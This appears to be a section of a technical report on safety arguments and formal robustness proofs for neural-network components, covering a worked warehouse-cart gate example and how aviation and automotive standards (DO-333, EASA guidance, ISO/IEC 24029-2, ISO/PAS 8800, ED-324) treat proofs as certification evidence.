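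Even so, a safety argument cannot prove a system safe. In a talk, Rushby (2017) gave several reasons: the world is uncertain, people's knowledge of it and of the system is incomplete, and their tools and reasoning may be flawed. He concluded that the overall argument is inductive. The later papers are compatible with this, because any doubt about the premises of a deductive step carries over to its conclusion. The aim is to confine all doubt to stated premises, where a reader can find it.

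In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon doubts that formalising arguments improves them enough to justify the cost, and warns that it may limit the audience to people who can read formal logic. The concern about audience applies more to Cheng and colleagues than to Assurance 2.0, which keeps its claims in ordinary language. As a result, the Assurance 2.0 software checks only that the claims connect, and people must judge whether each step is deductive. The software would probably have accepted the argument without E3 unless a reviewer had objected.

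The other objection is that an author can make any step deductive by adding the premise "if the lower claims are true, so is the higher one". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of taking an AI model offline within seven days of detecting a new kind of attack. Good monitoring and emergency procedures don't logically guarantee this, so the step relies on a linking premise. Someone still has to judge whether that premise is plausible, which depends on whether anyone has a credible objection to it.

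The same happens in Assurance 2.0. To make an argument over hazards deductive, Bloomfield and Rushby add the claim that the developer has identified all hazards. They suggest supporting this claim with evidence that someone diligently applied a well-accepted method. But diligent analysts can miss hazards, as the prostate-cancer tool's team did, so the step from the evidence to the claim is inductive. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that logic cannot assess how persuasive evidence is.

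The strict approach is probably most useful near a proof, where the missing premises are specific and a developer can often test them. Higher in the argument, it mainly requires the author to write down a judgement that someone would have to make anyway.

Strict logic does not give a confidence figure either. To estimate confidence in a conclusion, Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply the confidence in the lower claims, or add up the doubts if the claims might be related. With 100 independent claims at 99% each, multiplying gives 37% and adding the doubts leaves no confidence. Arguments of this size are realistic, as the one for the ACAS Xu hybrid controller had 120 elements. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use, partly because the results hardly depend on the shape of the argument. Their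 new formulas distinguish, for example, between claims about different circumstances and claims that support the same conclusion in different ways. Claims of the second kind can raise confidence.

### From a robustness proof to a component requirement

Suppose the warehouse cart has another small network, which uses a single sensor reading x to decide whether the gate ahead is open or closed. The component requirement, R, is that the component outputs "closed" whenever the gate is closed. The developer recorded readings of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 from a closed gate and verified local robustness at each one for a distance of 0.05. Write f for the verified network, g for the deployed component and C for the set of readings that a closed gate can produce in the operating domain. The argument has five premises:

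1. The verifier returned "proved" for all three recorded readings.
2. If the verifier returns "proved" for a reading a, then f(x) = f(a) for every x within 0.05 of a.
3. f(0.65), f(0.75) and f(0.85) are all "closed".
4. Every x in C is within 0.05 of a recorded reading, which means that it lies between 0.6 and 0.9.
5. g(x) = f(x) for every x in C.

**Conclusion (R):** g(x) is "closed" for every x in C.

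To derive R, take any x in C. By premise 4, x is within 0.05 of some recorded reading a. Premises 1 and 2 then imply that f(x) = f(a). By premise 3, this value is "closed", and by premise 5, g gives the same answer.

R does not follow without premise 4. Suppose f answers "closed" for readings of 0.55 or more and "open" below that, and dust on the sensor lowers the reading from a closed gate to 0.5. The other four premises are still true, but the component outputs "open" and the cart drives into the gate. No theorem prover could therefore derive R from premises 1, 2, 3 and 5.

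Premises 2, 4 and 5 are the familiar ones about soundness, coverage and deployment. Premise 3 is easy to forget, but without it the network could output "open" at all three readings.

No log of readings can establish premise 4 for every possible reading. As with the racing car's test runs, 2,995 independent readings that all lay between 0.6 and 0.9 would show, with 95% confidence, only that at least 99.9% of such readings lie in that range. The derivation still works if premise 4 and R are both changed to cover "at least 99.9% of readings". Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper recommends putting probabilities inside the claims like this when a case needs explicit numbers.

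### Recording the premises

Each premise needs a place in the written argument. Some are context, such as the type of gate, and others are assumptions, such as that nobody moves the sensor. For premises that need their own support, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues use assurance claim points in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. These are marks on the diagram where the author must argue separately that a reader can trust an item. Their template has six, for the operating environment, the safety requirements, the trained model, the development data, the test data and the verification evidence. At each point, the author lists the qualities the item should have and the activities that ensured them.

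The claim point on requirements matters even when the evidence is a proof. One of Picardi and colleagues' example requirements is that a small change to any input should not change the result, and the matching evidence is a mathematical guarantee of robustness. If inputs vary continuously, no classifier that gives more than one answer can meet this requirement, because some inputs lie on the boundary between two answers.

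*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) holds that separate confidence arguments are unnecessary if every inference and premise in the safety argument is justified. This is right for the gate argument, since all five premises are already explicit. Claim points are more useful when a premise is in a context box, where it would otherwise get no support.

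Assurance 2.0 separates a claim about the result from a claim about what the result means. For the gate, the first is "the verifier returned 'proved'" and the second is "the network's answer does not change near this reading". A side-claim about the tool's soundness connects them. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how much more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier returns "proved" for 90% of true properties and 0.1% of false ones. A "proved" result is then 900 times more likely if the property is true. But the three proofs would have come out the same with or without dust on the sensor, so they provide no evidence for premise 4.

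An author can also record defeaters, the reasons for doubt that Damour and colleagues included in their ACAS Xu argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists three types, which could take these forms for the gate:

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim may be false: in a trial, the component output "open" at a closed gate.
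- An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust evidence: the developer used a version of the verifier with a known bug.
- An undercutting defeater attacks an inference: the proofs stop at 0.6, and a closed gate may give a lower reading.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats every claim as true, false or unsupported. If a reviewer attaches "dust may lower the reading" to premise 4, the premise becomes unsupported, and so do R and every claim that depends on it. They do not become false, because the component might still give the right answer. Goal Structuring Notation has a similar extension for challenges, but leaves their effect on higher claims to expert judgement.

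Next, the developer tests a dusty sensor and gets a reading of 0.5 from a closed gate, which confirms the doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues say that the developer must then change the argument, and possibly the system, unless the remaining risk is insignificant enough to accept. Suppose the verifier has also proved the answer "open" for readings from 0.1 to 0.4. The developer could add a rule that outputs "closed" for any reading outside the proved regions, and then weaken premise 4 to "a closed gate never produces a reading between 0.1 and 0.4". The rule outputs "closed" for the dusty sensor's reading of 0.5, and R follows again if the deployed component applies the rule correctly.

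The new premise can still fail if thicker dust lowers the reading to 0.4. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the rationale for each doubt, the assumptions behind its assessment and its potential impact, especially when someone dismisses the doubt. The gate's card could note that the developer tested only a light layer of dust, so that a later reviewer knows to ask about a heavier one.

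## What aviation and automotive standards accept a proof as evidence for

Even a derivation with no missing premises, like the one for the warehouse gate, helps a developer only if the authority that approves the vehicle accepts the evidence behind it. Aviation authorities mostly judge such evidence against industry standards, many of which RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe write jointly. An authority can recognise a standard as a means of compliance, which is a route an applicant may follow to meet the regulations. One such standard has covered proofs for ordinary software since 2011, but the aviation texts on learned components are still drafts or provisional guidance.

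### When a proof may replace a test in ordinary software

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sorts software into levels by how severe a failure's effects would be, with level A for catastrophic ones. The developer writes requirements, tests the code against them and measures structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests have run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. Level B adds every outcome of every decision, and level A adds a check that each condition inside a decision can change that decision's outcome.

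DO-333, the formal methods supplement, allows a developer to replace some of these tests with proofs at any level, but never requires it. The developer has to meet several conditions:

- The notation has a precise mathematical meaning.
- The developer justifies that the method is sound.
- The developer describes and justifies every assumption, for example about the target computer or the range of the data.
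- If the proof is about source code, the developer shows that the property still holds for the compiled program.
- If proofs replace structural coverage, the developer shows that the requirements are complete, so that every input has a specified output, and that the code does nothing unintended.

Some tests on the target computer remain necessary whatever the developer has proved.

Structural coverage reveals very little about a neural network. Suppose the code for the warehouse cart's network is a loop that applies the same "if negative, output zero" step to each unit. A single test at x = 0.25 turns the first unit off and the second on, so it runs every statement and both outcomes of the decision. That test would meet the coverage rule for any weights that leave one unit on and one off. DO-333's replacement for coverage is therefore attractive for networks, but it is also the condition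 that they meet least well:

| Condition in DO-333 | How far a neural-network proof meets it |
|---|---|
| Precise notation | Met for the network and for limits on numbers, but "a pedestrian is in the picture" has no formula |
| Sound method | Usually met on paper for exact arithmetic; the program needs separate evidence |
| Justified assumptions | The developer has to supply them, including the input region, the number format and any plant model |
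| Property holds for the compiled program | Not automatic, because the verifier usually reads a network file and the vehicle runs compiled code |
| Complete requirements | Met by the ACAS Xu lookup table at its grid points, but not by the ten *Reluplex* properties or by stability |

A network that always outputs zero satisfies the cart's 1.5 m/s speed limit, so the limit alone is not a complete set of requirements. A developer could still use a proof that a network obeys the limit in place of tests of that requirement. For image classifiers, nobody can write the complete requirements, which is often why the developer chose a network.

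### Qualifying the verifier

DO-333's soundness condition applies to the method, and a companion standard, DO-330, covers the tool that carries it out. A tool needs qualification if a developer uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required step and nobody checks its output. DO-330 has five qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

A verifier can miss an error in the vehicle's software but cannot introduce one, so it normally falls under TQL-5, where the developer writes down what the tool must do in the project and tests it against that description. It needs TQL-4 if the software is at level A or B and the developer also uses the result to justify skipping steps other than the one the tool automates. TQL-4 also requires evidence from the tool's own development, which may be hard to get for a research verifier.

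Testing a verifier on problems with known answers fits TQL-5 well. Qualification applies to a particular version of a tool in a particular use. A new version can introduce new errors, as happened with ESBMC, so a developer who updated a verifier would have to repeat at least some of the qualification work.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI-based tools. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Otherwise, the level of qualification should match the risk. Most neural-network verifiers are not themselves AI-based, but the principle suits them. If a small program checks every proof certificate, the developer could put most of the qualification effort into that checker. The rules on tools are unlikely to change soon, as EUROCAE expects to revise ED-215, the European equivalent of DO-330,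 in 2029, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

### EASA's concept paper

EASA sets out its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It replaces the parts of software assurance that do not fit trained weights with objectives for the data, the training and the trained model. Three of them bear directly on proofs:

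- **Stability:** the applicant verifies that the trained model stays stable over the whole domain for which the component is designed.
- **Robustness:** the applicant verifies the model's behaviour in adverse conditions.
- **Completeness:** the applicant confirms that the verification activities are complete. This is a check on the developer's work and has nothing to do with whether a verifier is complete in the mathematical sense.

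Further objectives require repeating the stability and robustness checks on the model that runs on the target hardware, which addresses the premise about the deployed network.

Formal proof is allowed but not required for these objectives, and EASA cites the bearing-life project, ForMuLA, as an example of its use. However, local proofs do not easily satisfy the phrase "whole domain". Proofs at sampled points, like those for the Airbus stress model, can meet the stability objective only as part of a statistical argument. The box-by-box proofs for ACAS Xu come much closer to meeting the objective as literally worded, at least for the speeds they cover.

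EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. It can still invoke the paper in a single project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how an applicant will deal with a particular certification issue. EASA also reports applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that the existing rules do not cover. An applicant can therefore agree with EASA that a proof counts as evidence in one project, without any general rule that it counts in the next.

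EASA notes that aviation's high safety standards are leading some applicants to return to knowledge-based AI, which uses explicit rules instead of trained weights. The compressed ACAS Xu tables, which need no neural network, reflect a similar preference for functions that a reviewer can check exactly.

### What MLEAP adds

EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways to meet the objectives. The final report, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024), describes three test cases: transcribing air traffic control speech, detecting damage on aircraft from images, and ACAS Xu. One of the project's three tasks was to evaluate methods for checking robustness and stability and to recommend how to use them. According to the disclaimer, these recommendations are the contractors' opinions and do not bind EASA, so MLEAP does not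 make a proof mandatory.

Whether a proof is useful for a test case depends on the target. The ACAS Xu network was meant to fit the lookup tables completely, which a developer can check exactly. The other two targets were rates, a 10% word error rate for the speech system and 95% accuracy for damage detection. As with the road-sign detector, proofs of local stability do not imply such rates.

Galibert and colleagues tried methods for assessing whether a dataset is complete and representative, and found that few measure either property directly and all needed expert analysis. A developer who claims that the verified points represent the operating domain will therefore have to defend that claim partly by judgement. MLEAP also warns that some mathematical bounds on a model's generalisation correlate negatively with how well it actually generalises, so a correct bound can be a poor way to choose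 between networks.

One of the contractors, Numalis, has a commercial interest in formal methods. Project slides published by EASA list formal analysis among the company's software products and describe Numalis as an editor of the ISO/IEC standard on AI robustness. The recommendations may still be right, but this interest is a reason to check them against results from people without a product to sell.

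### The ISO/IEC standard on formal methods

The standard in question is the most specific of these texts about proofs. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), numbered 24029-2, is a voluntary standard for any industry on how to select, apply and manage formal methods. It defines four criteria:

| Criterion | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
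| Stability | How far the output stays the same when inputs change | The bearing estimate moves by at most 20 hours for a 5% change in vibration |
| Sensitivity | How far the output varies when inputs change | How much the estimate moves for a given change in vibration |
| Relevance | How the inputs rank by their effect on the output | Vibration affects the estimate more than cabin temperature does |
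| Reachability | Whether an AI agent can reach a set of states in a given environment | Two aircraft under ACAS Xu come within 500 feet of each other |

Only reachability describes the whole system, so it is the criterion closest to a hazard. The other three describe the network on its own.

In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The ISO/IEC standard requires a stability property if the developer wants to prove that a network still performs well with noisy inputs, and recommends using such properties only where the expected behaviour is regular. It also requires clearly defined attributes for the domain, but only recommends that the training data be representative of the data in use. These provisions do not make a proof necessary for a safe system. The introduction says that statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness but that proving it takes formal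 analysis, and it describes formal methods as a complement to other methods.

ISO/IEC notes that the guarantee from a local proof does not extend to other samples in the dataset. It gives air traffic collision avoidance as a suitable case for global properties, because each input has a physical meaning and a developer can define its valid range. Valid combinations of pixels are much harder to define.

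ISO/IEC treats stability as one of the properties to examine when assessing robustness, while EASA sets separate objectives for the two. Galibert and colleagues add that EASA's concept of robustness can differ from ISO/IEC's because it includes edge cases, outliers and inputs unlike the training data. A proof about inputs near one test image might therefore count as robustness evidence under ISO/IEC but only as stability evidence under EASA.

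The published standard also appears to contain editing errors. A note to the definition of sensitivity states that a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its output when input changes are informative, which contradicts the definition. The 2022 draft had this right. The entry for "model checking" contains the draft's definition of "model". Safety arguments that use these terms should include their own definitions.

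### Road vehicles

Conventional road-vehicle software follows ISO 26262, which grades hazards by an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. To check the design and code of software units, it recommends formal verification at levels C and D and makes no recommendation for or against it at A and B. It also grades confidence in tools by whether a tool's error could affect safety and how likely someone is to notice the error.

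ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues before or instead of a full international standard. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI part of the vehicle and write an assurance argument that the part meets them. They may use a proof as evidence for a requirement, such as that a speed command never exceeds a limit, but a proof is not mandatory. A requirement stated as a rate would still need test data.

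ISO/PAS 8800 does not make ISO 26262's recommendation of formal verification a requirement for neural networks, and the two documents cover different things. Proving that matrix multiplication code has no overflow is useful at ASIL D, but the same proof would hold for a network that cannot recognise a pedestrian.

### ED-324 and the rules that may cite it

The document most likely to fill the gap in aviation is a joint draft by EUROCAE (as ED-324) and the US-based engineering standards body SAE (as ARP6983). The joint group began in 2019 and hopes that authorities will recognise the result as a means of compliance.

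EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft, then titled "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI". The current title refers to machine learning instead of AI. EUROCAE's annual report describes extensive comments and gives a publication target of the third quarter of 2026. In late October 2026, its *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

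A developer therefore cannot yet cite ED-324 as requiring, recommending or allowing a proof for any claim. The argument patterns that Gabreau and colleagues applied to ACAS Xu show one possible use of a proof, but they come from a free interpretation of an earlier draft. EUROCAE plans a separate report, targeted for June 2027, on reinforcement learning and its gaps relative to ED-324. This suggests that the first edition will not fully cover controllers trained by reinforcement learning, such as those of the small racing car.

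EASA's own rules are also still proposals. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. According to EUROCAE's annual report, the proposal refers to the draft of ED-324. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual aviation domains, was still to come.

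The first proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA (2026) has also consulted on a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a human may be remote or absent. An unmanned aircraft that avoided collisions without a pilot's involvement would probably count as advanced automation. Comments on that draft closed on 12 August 2026, so it is even further from being a rule than the first proposal.

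The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual applications instead of general rules. It began formal work on machine learning around 2022 and handles new certification questions through issue papers, which record a problem in one project and how the applicant will resolve it. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours small steps and the use of industry standards. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. A proof about fixed weights suits learned AI, but would no longer apply to learning AI after its first update. Under the FAA's approach, an applicant may propose a proof as evidence but does not have to, and acceptance in one project does not guarantee acceptance in another.

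### How much of the domain a proof must cover

None of these texts specifies how much of the operating domain a proof must cover at each criticality level. DO-178C requires stricter structural coverage as criticality rises from level C to level A, but there is no agreed equivalent for regions of a network's input space.

A single percentage would be a poor rule anyway, because the risk from unproved inputs depends on how the system handles them. In the ACAS Xu hybrid controller, unproved boxes take up memory but don't reduce safety. If the network had to handle those boxes itself, they would add risk directly. Suppose that a wrong answer on any single input could be catastrophic, that the network runs once a second, and that the limit is the 10⁻⁹ per flight hour mentioned earlier. Without other evidence about the unproved inputs, they could make up only about 3 in 10 trillion of the inputs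 met in use. Local proofs around test images can't realistically cover that much, but a proof over a whole region might if the network has only a few physical inputs.

The criticality level also depends on the aircraft. According to EUROCAE's annual report, a catastrophic failure leads to level A on a large passenger aircraft but may require only level C on many small ones. The same network with the same proof could therefore have to meet different requirements, and any coverage rule would need to specify whether the required coverage falls with the level.

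ISO/IEC lists "inconclusive" as a possible result, but there is no agreed limit on how many inconclusive results a developer may leave. There is also no common rule for choosing the size of the input changes, or for how closely a plant model must match the real vehicle. DO-333's requirement to justify every assumption applies to both in principle, but the developer and the authority must agree on what justification is sufficient.
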